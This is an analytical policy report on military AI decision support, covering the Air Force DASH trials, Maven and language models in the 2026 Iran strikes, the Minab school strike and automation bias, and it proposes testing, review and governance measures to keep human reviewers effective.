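This finding suggests that a military that gives its officers a half-day course on AI might move them from excessive doubt to excessive trust. The evidence is only suggestive, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The researchers also compared people who already differed in knowledge, so the study does not show how a course would change any one person. Most people have also used AI far more since the study.

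Officers are a different population from the radiologists, with training and a professional reason to distrust convenient answers. Research on officers has recorded their attitudes more often than their behaviour. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reported in 2023 that trust in AI could not be assumed among the American officers he surveyed. That is mildly reassuring, but the radiologists would probably also have said that they check before they agree, so the survey may not show how officers behave.

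### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials that gave software to battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. The trials were called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the April tools worked out which actions toward something on the battlefield, such as striking or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. The September tools matched weapons to targets, and the December tools produced whole courses of action, for instance for long-range strikes and cyber operations.

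Six company teams and one military team built tools for the December trial. The operators included junior and senior enlisted personnel and officers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The organisers added weather as a problem for the crews because aircraft can't fly through a storm, and programmers may find that constraint hard to build in.

In September the tools answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Smith (2026) reports in *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* that in December the tools took seconds to do work that took minutes by traditional methods.

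In September the Air Force also counted errors and found that the software's rate was on par with the human rate, although the companies had built the tools in two weeks. In December it judged, in its own initial analysis, that 97% of the options from the best tools were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced in about 19 minutes.

These results are good evidence that software can draft valid plans. They are weaker evidence that it plans twice as well as people, because they compare the best of several tools with the human crews in general. The graders may also have been influenced if they could tell which options came from software. And a valid plan isn't necessarily a good one. A strike that has enough fuel, arrives on time and uses the right weapon can still hit an unimportant target or be ambushed.

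People and AI tools with the same error rate can also produce very different numbers of errors. If one option in ten is flawed, a crew that writes ten options has one bad one to find. A tool that writes 300 for the same problem, as the two companies' tools did on average, produces 30 bad ones. Reading all 300 at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, far longer than the human crews needed to write their own. In practice people will look at the top three or four, so the ranking will exclude most options before anyone considers them.

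Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, described that arrangement to SIGNAL Media. A human *in* the loop helps build the decision. With a human *on* the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and ranks them, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Ohlund said that the service had only begun to understand how to generate courses of action by machine and might want to limit the machine's part in ethical decisions.

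The published results don't include how often operators caught a bad recommendation, which is the most important measurement here. Smith reports that operators grew more confident in the tools as the December trial went on. That confidence may have been justified, or it may have been the start of automation bias, and a questionnaire can't show which. Testers could help settle the question by slipping in a few bad plans, such as ones that send a tanker through a storm, and counting how many the operators approve. The Air Force scheduled three more trials for 2026 and could try this in them.

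### AI in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the campaign soon became the largest known use of AI decision support in war. American officials have publicly described much of what the Maven Smart System did. Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference on 12 March that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

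Reports differ on what the language models inside Maven did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Claude may not have been the only model used. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the administration acknowledged in a federal lawsuit that it had used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran.

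The difference between those two accounts of Claude affects how much judgment is left to people. When a model marks points of interest, an analyst still has to identify each one. A ranked list of targets makes much of that work look finished, so the officer is left only to look for a reason to object.

### How much time each target gets

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average. Each review could have taken longer than that, because people can review targets in parallel. If 20 reviewers each worked the full 24 hours without a pause, every target could get about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time.

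The 20 reviewers are an assumption, since the real number isn't public. The number comes from an Army team of 20 that used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table also assumes 20 reviewers for two other rates that Kane and Chaudhry give: the campaign's 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and the 5,000 targets in one day that a book on Project Maven describes.

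| Pace | One target every | Time for each, with 20 reviewers working nonstop | Time for each, if those 20 work one 8-hour shift a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 5,000 in a day | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

The last column is more realistic because people sleep. If two officers must look at every target separately, the time available for each look halves again, to about five minutes on the first day.

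A fair objection is that this arithmetic measures the pace of attack, while militaries prepare many targets long before a war starts. If an analyst spent a week on a missile factory in 2024, reviewers on the first day of the war need only confirm that nothing has changed, and ten minutes might be enough. But the earlier work is reliable only if someone makes that last check and does it well.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) interviews Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks the time for review is exceedingly short and that mistakes will follow. Feldstein also doubts that the speed achieved much because, in his view, leaders confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. Officials cited by Axios said that by July Cooper was reporting that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in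 late November.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

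According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, the local prosecutor gave a death toll of 156, including 120 children, and UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given a total of 168. Shalev also reports that Cooper acknowledged in May that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, and by late November the Department of Defense had not released its findings.

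The explanation of how it happened comes mostly from unnamed officials. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises early reports that the targeting data was out of date, and treats using that data as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note was lost between systems that didn't exchange information.

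A later account puts more of the blame on commanders. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets.

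These accounts are compatible, but they describe different failures. In the first, the people who needed a fact about one building never received it. In the second, they received a general warning and went ahead. Better software might fix the first failure, but it wouldn't help with the second unless it could stop an approval.

AI's role is still in dispute. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, according to *The New York Times*, and more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. O'Connor notes that several media reports, citing US officials, list over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. But no public evidence shows that a model picked the school or misread an image of it.

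The UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, rather than being hit by a stray missile aimed at the base. The coordinates could have come from an old record of the base, so this finding doesn't show that anyone knew the building was a school. The US government rejects their report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and President Trump has suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

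Outdated records can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeters had relied on outdated maps and databases. If AI contributed at Minab, it most plausibly did so indirectly. If software can turn a database into 1,000 strikes in a day, many more of the database's errors can lead to strikes before anyone finds them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies current tasks can speed up such errors.

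If the reporting is right, lack of time was not the main problem. The wall had been standing for about ten years, and a few minutes with a recent image or a search engine might have been enough to find it. An analyst had noticed the change, but the information did not reach the reviewers, and senior officers were unwilling to let a warning delay them. A lower-ranking officer who wanted to wait would have had to argue against commanders who had already decided not to.

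A fuller answer would need a review that had not started by early July. According to Cohen, analysts normally follow a noteworthy strike with a third stage of damage assessment, in which they go through all the relevant images and intelligence. Nobody ordered that stage for Minab. One US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Meanwhile, sources told CNN that Central Command shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets.

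*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, but a change over time in one war can't show that the software caused it.

### Israel's target-recommendation systems

Israel used AI to recommend targets in Gaza before the United States did so on this scale in Iran. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings, and its Lavender system rates people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

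The officers also said that a sample check had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking whether a person was male did not depend on the software, but it would hardly help anyone find these mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to examine the system.

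### Ways to keep people thinking, and their cost

One remedy is for people to record their own judgment before they see the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

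Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make 199 people think before accepting AI advice, such as having them give their own answer first or making them wait. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Officers may look for ways around such steps if they find them irritating.

Judging every target blind would also lose most of the time the software saves. A headquarters could instead judge a random sample this way. Examining 50 of 1,000 targets from scratch, at half an hour each, would take analysts 25 hours, or about three shifts. They might miss a bad target among the other 950, but they would learn whether the list as a whole had a problem, provided they finished before the strikes.

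Another approach is to show people the evidence along with the AI's recommendation. Experiments with explanations have had mixed results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the answer much easier to check. In their maze tasks, highlighting the AI's path let people see at once if it ran through a wall.

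In a targeting tool, a paragraph explaining why a building is probably military may do more harm than good. The latest image, its date and the name of the person who last verified the entry are more useful, because an officer can check them. After the Minab strike, Central Command reportedly tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software is well suited to comparing dates across databases, because the task is narrow and the results can be checked.

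But if the reports about Minab are right, a warning that people can dismiss isn't enough. The software could refuse to pass on a target with stale data until a named officer has looked at a new image. This would take a lot of staff time at the start of a war. If 300 of 1,000 entries were out of date and each took an hour to verify, the staff would need about 38 extra shifts. They could do much of that work in peacetime, when it is less urgent, but they would have to fit it around their other tasks. Intelligence agencies had for years given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles.

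Planted errors test whether people are still checking. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags. The practice is worthwhile because people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. An officer checking software that is wrong once in 100 times is in much the same position.

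If a headquarters plants 20 false targets among 1,000 and its reviewers reject 12, their catch rate is 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The planted targets add only about 2% to what the reviewers read. A planted target could reach a pilot, so the software must remove it as soon as the reviewer decides, and the headquarters should rehearse the process in exercises before trying it in a war. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted targets. The test covers only errors that staff think to plant, so planting only mislabelled lorries would not show how reviewers handle a school whose file is out of date.

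A cap on tempo would directly protect the time reviewers have. Nobody appears to have tested one in a working headquarters, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and common sense. If 20 reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on every target, they can approve at most 320 a day, and the first 1,000 would take just over three days. That delay could be a serious military disadvantage, because mobile launchers move and an opponent who survives the first night can hide things or shoot back.

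The military could keep the pace, though, by hiring more reviewers. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 63 people working one eight-hour shift. That is far fewer than the 2,000 who did targeting work in 2003, so most of the savings from AI would remain. A cap could also apply only to fixed targets, such as the building in Minab, and exempt those that are about to move.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, raises the related objection that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A complete halt in the middle of a war is hard to imagine, but pausing only the strikes that depend on the same database would be easier to defend.

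A second reviewer helps only if the two people can make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of bad targets, both will miss only 4%. If both look at the same old photograph with the same label, they may miss nearly the same 20%. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what an automated aid missed and to follow it when it was wrong. Training focused on automation bias made people less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, but no less likely to miss what it missed.

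The second reviewer should therefore work from other sources, answer to a different superior and look for reasons not to strike. Specialists in civilian harm do roughly that job, and the Department of Defense has been cutting them. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the department dismissed key staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. At the campaign's average pace of 342 strikes a day, one person on an eight-hour shift would have 84 seconds to review each strike.

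## How senior decision-makers take part in development and testing

If CNN's sources are right about Minab, senior commanders set aside the warnings about old intelligence, and better training for the analysts below them would not have changed that. The third measure in Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief, involving leaders in development and testing, is meant for people at the commanders' level.

### What a staff cannot do for its commander

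Staff officers can measure a risk, but they usually lack the authority to accept it. For example, a supply officer may know that a tool misses one ammunition shortage in ten. Reducing the misses would mean sending more convoys along a shelled road. The commander is responsible for both the gunners and the drivers, and so has to weigh one group's safety against the other's.

Leaders also know which questions they need a tool to answer. Speakers repeatedly told the National Academies committee that test requirements should reflect the needs of users as well as developers and testers. One speaker wanted developers to meet users at the start of the design phase, partly so that users would learn how testing works. A general who takes advice from a tool is one of its users. If staff guess what the general wants, they may end up with a well-tested tool that answers the wrong question.

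Finally, commanders have a reason to help test decision aids that they don't have for a helicopter's engine. An engine failure is obvious to everyone on board, but a decision aid may fail while its screen looks normal. A leader who has only seen the tool work has little idea what to look for, and in a crisis may have only a few minutes, a screen and one tired adviser.

### One commander and one ammunition tool

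The ammunition tool that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco sketched can show what this work involves. Imagine a corps commander with 40 artillery batteries, which are units of about six guns each. (The corps and all its figures are invented.)

The commander starts by stating the decision the tool must support. Every evening at six, the commander decides which division gets priority for ammunition, and a convoy takes 12 hours to reach the front, so the commander needs to know by six which batteries will run out the next day. The engineers had proposed to forecast how many shells the whole corps will fire the next day, because they have good data on totals. But a correct total is little help if the shells are in the wrong place, and a warning at midnight comes too late. The commander's requirement changes both what the tool must produce and the deadline testers will hold it to.

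Next, the commander approves the thresholds and limits. On an average day four batteries run short. The engineers can make the tool more sensitive, but it then raises more false warnings, and each one sends out a needless convoy. The staff sets out the choice over 30 days:

| Sensitivity | Shortages flagged | Shortages missed | Needless convoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 12 | 150 |
| Medium | 95% | 6 | 360 |
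| High | 99% | About 1 | 750 |

Moving from the low setting to medium prevents six missed shortages but requires 210 more convoys, or 35 for each shortage prevented. Moving from medium to high requires about 80 for each. The commander decides that even 35 is too many and chooses the low setting. The commander also sets a limit on the tool's use. If more than a third of the stock reports are over a day old, the tool must stop ranking batteries and the staff must telephone them instead.

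Testers then run an exercise in which they deliberately make the tool fail. They freeze one division's stock reports while the screen still shows the current time. Later they double the rate of fire, which takes the tool outside its operating conditions. The commander knows that there will be faults, but not when. Over three days the commander receives 20 ammunition briefings, six of them faulty, and testers record which ones the commander challenges. They must also count challenges to the sound briefings, because a commander who challenges all 20 will catch every fault but have no time for other duties.

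Suppose the commander challenges five of the six faulty briefings and two of the 14 sound ones. That result is encouraging, but with only six faulty briefings, the commander's true rate of catching them could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The exercise is therefore more useful for training than for measurement. Testers should also switch the tool off for six hours to see whether the staff can still plan without it.

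In the full test, the tool flagged 182 of 200 shortages, or 91%, which meets the threshold. The commander asks where it did worst. In quiet sectors it flagged 154 of 160 shortages, but among units under attack it flagged only 28 of 40, or 70%. The tool passed because most of the shortages were in quiet sectors, where they mattered least. A commander needs no technical training to ask where a tool did worst, what the testers left out, or whether the software has changed since the test.

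The commander can now refuse the tool, wait for a better version or accept it with conditions. A one-page note is better than a signature on a 200-page test report, which would show very little about what the commander understood. The note might record that version 4 misses about three in ten shortages among units under attack, and that supply officers will telephone those units every afternoon. The acceptance would expire after six months, or earlier if the software changes or a new commander takes over.

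Two months later a battery runs out of shells during an assault. The tool had flagged the shortage, but a planner had set the screen to show only one division, so retraining the model would not fix the problem. The commander has to decide whether to suspend the tool, change the display or carry on, and then amend the note. The review should also cover near misses. If a fifth of shortages affect units under attack, the tool will have missed about 14 of these shortages in two months, and the afternoon calls should have caught most of them. If the calls caught only half, the condition that made the risk acceptable isn't working.

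### The XVIII Airborne Corps and Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the fullest public account of senior officers helping to develop a real decision aid. It describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise.

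Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in 2020 the corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". The first experiment with Maven took place that August and, in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's words, "did not go especially well". Many soldiers doubted that AI was useful for artillery, and one said bluntly that it didn't work. By 2022 Maven was central to how the corps chose and struck targets.

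In between, the corps ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Troops practised finding a target, checking that it was lawful, ranking it, assigning it to a unit and firing. They began with simple simulations and worked up to live rounds. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon got to use each new version. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them. At times the programme gave two companies the same task and compared the results. It also hired another firm, MORSE, to test continuously. After a few years, passing on a target took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

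Kurilla's main contribution to the method was to judge progress by how efficiently the corps could strike targets rather than by software milestones. This let the team abandon ideas that weren't working. Two colonels did most of the daily work: Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's use of AI for artillery, and Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven at the Pentagon. Probasco credits them with knowing operations, technology and contracting, a combination few officers have.

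The soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. The third measure is supposed to produce these habits, but the account describes them in operators. It has no example of a general catching a failure, or of testers planting one for a general to find.

The case is also a single success story, told largely by people who helped to build the system. The corps had money, backing from the deputy secretary of defence and a commander who wanted the project to work. There is no similar corps whose commander was not involved to compare it with, and image recognition was improving everywhere in those years. The case is good evidence that repeated exercises with users and engineers together can make a poor tool useful, but much weaker evidence of how much the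 general's own involvement mattered.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq on urgent targets with roughly 20 people in its own cell, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This is the corps's best-known result, though it is better known in a less careful form, that 20 people did targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

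Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the figure to a joint analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Under an agreement, the corps gave the researchers data from Maven and access to training. But Probasco's paper doesn't give a method or source for the comparison. It doesn't define performance, list who belonged to the 2,000, or specify whether the corps matched the old cell in an exercise or on a deployment.

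The two figures may not cover the same kinds of staff. The 20 people worked inside the corps's cell, while the 2,000 appear to include staff who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere. If so, a fair comparison would also count the people behind Maven, including engineers from at least 21 companies. If each company had ten people on the project, the ratio would fall from 100 to 1 to about 9 to 1, without counting anyone who ran the satellites or labelled the images. Communications and sensors also improved between 2003 and 2022, so the difference can't all be due to AI.

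The comparison also leaves out errors. If performance means the number of targets handled or the time taken, a team could match the old cell while striking more wrong targets. A large saving in labour is still plausible, since Maven replaced a manual process of collecting data, seeking permission and matching weapons to targets. But leaders given the figure should also ask for the error rate.

That matters more as the Army aims to make targeting decisions faster. Its leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, and nobody would be free to check it.

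### Formal roles for senior officials

Maven depended on officers who happened to take an interest. Governments have also written senior involvement into rules, though not always for decision aids.

The most demanding procedure is the senior review in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense rule on autonomous weapons. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. They verify seven points each time. In the first review they look mainly at designs and plans, such as a plan for realistic testing. In the second they look for evidence that the tests took place, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that commanders have training on its limits. If the algorithms,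 targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon may need both reviews again.

The review would be a good template for decision aids, but the directive doesn't cover them. It is also hard to tell whether the review would catch a bad system, because no weapon had been required to undergo it as of 2019, according to a department spokesperson cited by Human Rights Watch. CSIS took the lack of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour, but it could equally mean that programmes designed their weapons to fit the exempt categories.

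The National Academies committee proposed a different role for the US Air Force, a senior champion for AI testing. This would be a general or senior civilian with experience of both AI and testing, who would have money, staff and direct access to the Secretary of the Air Force. The committee found that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tests AI. In 2022 the service had given the commander of a test unit a second job as chief of AI testing, which the committee welcomed but considered too weak. Its precedent was General Ellen Pawlikowski, whom the Air Force put in charge of experimentation after an earlier study called for one person to be responsible for it. Her example shows that a champion can get a large organisation to act, but not that testing improves as a result. A champion for the whole service would also not be the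 person relying on any particular tool.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI, including decision aids. Greater ethical risk requires more senior approval. A service or command can approve minor and moderate risks, while the most serious go to one of the ministry's top officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, it must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

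The ministry's use of residual risk to set the approval level could undermine this scheme. Residual risk is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A targeting aid might be a severe risk on its own but only a moderate one if analysts check every output. It would then go to a lower level for approval because of a human check that often fails, as the research on automation bias shows. Reviewers could rate such a system again, assuming that analysts miss half of its errors, and use the higher of the two ratings.

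The officers have started work, and 17 organisations have one, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry doesn't expect them to judge individual systems, and they do not act as developers, testers or certifiers. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage". Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a newer handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre sets out how project teams should pass problems up to these officers, which should help a bad test result reach someone senior.

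| Role | What the person does | Covers decision aids? | Will the person rely on the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior reviewers | Approve an autonomous weapon before development and before use | No | Rarely |
| Proposed US Air Force champion | Changes how the service tests AI | Yes | No |
| UK Responsible AI Senior Officer | Oversees governance and accepts risk at handover | Yes | Not necessarily |

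None of these roles requires the commander who will use a tool to have seen it fail. A military could add that requirement fairly easily by having commanders complete one exercise with induced failures before their headquarters receives a decision aid.

### Teaching leaders to recognise failure

Much of the training on decision aids is for commanders' staffs. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes a course whose graduates can load data into Maven and build applications and AI agents for their units or commanders. Such training is useful, but it could widen the gap between the officers who know how a display was made and the commander who reads it. In Britain, over half of the defence organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics by late 2025, but many had not.

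*The Boyd Loop Explanation of Artificial Intelligence for Policy Makers* (Yanoschik and Jones, 2024) proposes a way to teach senior leaders about AI using a cycle that officers already know, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, devised it to explain air combat, where the pilot who completes the cycle faster tends to win. The paper explains AI as a means of running many such cycles quickly and at the same time. This explanation is easy to grasp, but its stated purpose is to overcome leaders' apprehension. It would teach them why the software is fast, but perhaps little about where it fails.

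Instructors could use the same cycle to teach leaders how recommendations go wrong. Old stock reports cause errors in observing, a lorry labelled as a launcher causes errors in orienting, and a ranking based on somebody else's priorities causes errors in deciding. An instructor could give leaders a faulty recommendation and ask them to find the stage where it went wrong.

Yanoschik and Jones cite as evidence experiments that an Army battle laboratory ran from 2019 to 2023 with an AI-enabled command system. Soldiers were very cautious at first, but later groups trusted the system sooner and did better on their missions. Those groups also had an improved concept of employment, based on what earlier groups had learned, so the results don't isolate the effect of education. The participants were soldiers from operational units, not senior leaders. Trusting the system sooner is also an improvement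 only if the system is trustworthy, and the reported results don't cover whether participants got better at spotting its failures.

Short courses might even increase automation bias, a risk raised in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. A war college could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving half of a group of officers a standard briefing and the other half an exercise with induced failures, then planting one fault in a later exercise for everyone. If the briefing leads to a 50% catch rate and the exercise to 70%, about 90 officers in each half would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The college should also count false challenges and repeat the test a year later to see how much the officers remember.

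### Time, rotation, demonstrations and pressure

Senior leaders have little time for development and testing. The ammunition tool might take its commander about 12 hours a year, on top of exercises that would happen anyway. One such tool is manageable, but 30 would take 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The commander should therefore take part only for the two or three tools whose failure could change a decision to attack, withdraw or escalate, and delegate work on the others.

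Taking part in development and testing works less well for the most senior leaders. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who must approve autonomous weapons twice, also co-chairs the department's AI Futures Steering Committee, as LawAI notes. A president is unlikely to spend 12 hours on missile-warning software. A deputy could take part instead, but would not be the one deciding when a warning comes. For such leaders, the realistic minimum may be one short exercise in which the warning turns out to be false.

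Commanders also move on, often after two or three years, and take what they have learned with them. Kurilla left the corps to lead US Central Command and brought a data-centred approach that used elements of Maven, so rotation spread the knowledge. His successor at the corps, General Chris Donahue, kept the project going. Kurilla had left Central Command by the time it used Maven against Iran, but Admiral Cooper, who was then in charge, had been his deputy. That kind of overlap is probably the best protection against losing what a commander has learned, though no public source shows how much Cooper had seen of the system's failures.

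If a commander's acceptance expires when they leave, their successor must read the note, go through an exercise with faults and sign a new acceptance. Britain has a similar rule for when a system moves, which requires the receiving officer to accept the risk. With 90-day development cycles, a commander who stays for two years will see about eight versions of a tool, so commanders also need to renew their acceptance while they remain in post.

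Leaders can attend many demonstrations and learn almost nothing. Jason Brown, whom Probasco quotes, says that companies are tired of "innovation theater", in which enthusiasts pay for demonstrations without a plan to measure and learn from them. A contractor whose tool works 60% of the time can easily find five scenarios in which it works perfectly, but if the leader draws five at random from a large set, the chance that all five succeed is about 8%. Testers should therefore keep the set of scenarios, and the leader should draw from it on the day of the demonstration. It also helps to start each meeting with the worst failure since the previous meeting.

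The most serious objection to senior leaders' involvement is that it could make the testing worse. A commander who has spent two years on a tool, and promised superiors that it will work, may not want to hear that it doesn't. Testers whose careers depend on that commander will notice. Without being ordered to change a result, they can choose an easier scenario, describe a failure as a training problem, or postpone testing in bad weather. Kurilla's public ambition for an AI-enabled corps could have had this effect, but Probasco reports no sign that it did. Operators felt free to switch off algorithms that were getting worse.

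The usual reply is to use independent testers. MORSE was separate from the companies that wrote the algorithms, but it worked for the same programme. Testers are more independent if an office outside the commander's chain of command writes their appraisals, controls their budget and receives their report at the same time as the commander. This protects them only if that office has enough staff to do the work. The commander can still suggest scenarios and question the findings, and may decide to use a tool that has failed a test, because a war may leave no better choice. But the commander should not be able to edit the report, and should have to give written reasons for overriding it.

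## Who enforces the measures and who can waive them

Independent testers cannot help if a senior official waives the test. In the United States, the Department of Defense sets most of the rules on testing and using AI decision support systems, and it can usually waive them. The President, Congress, the courts and AI suppliers can each limit its freedom to do so, and all of them became involved in 2026.

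### Thirty days from release to use

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Pete Hegseth. He ordered CDAO, the department's AI office, to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. By contrast, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

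The 30 days have to cover contracts, security approval and installation as well as testing. Suppose the other steps take 20 days, and a headquarters uses the remaining ten to run one realistic exercise a day. If all ten succeeded, the headquarters could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Automated tests of the model alone are far quicker, but they can't show what tired analysts will do with its answers.

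Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, security approval, contracting and hiring. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

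The strategy also changes what the department rewards. CDAO must measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those figures. It must also track deployment speed for a set of showcase projects, including one on AI agents for battle management and decision support. None of these measures is an error rate, although "mission impact" could include one. Usage is a poor guide to quality, because a staff that has stopped checking a tool's answers will probably use it more.

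### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The board appears able to waive most of the safeguards for decision aids, including the department's testing manuals and its 2020 ethical principles. The table compares these safeguards with other limits on the department.

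| Safeguard | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing before a major weapons programme enters full production | Act of Congress | Congress |
| Manuals on testing AI | Department policy | Barrier Removal Board |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Department directive | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Ending contracts with suppliers that repeatedly go against White House AI policy | Presidential memorandum | Agency heads, for up to a year |
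| A supplier's limits on use | Contract | The supplier |

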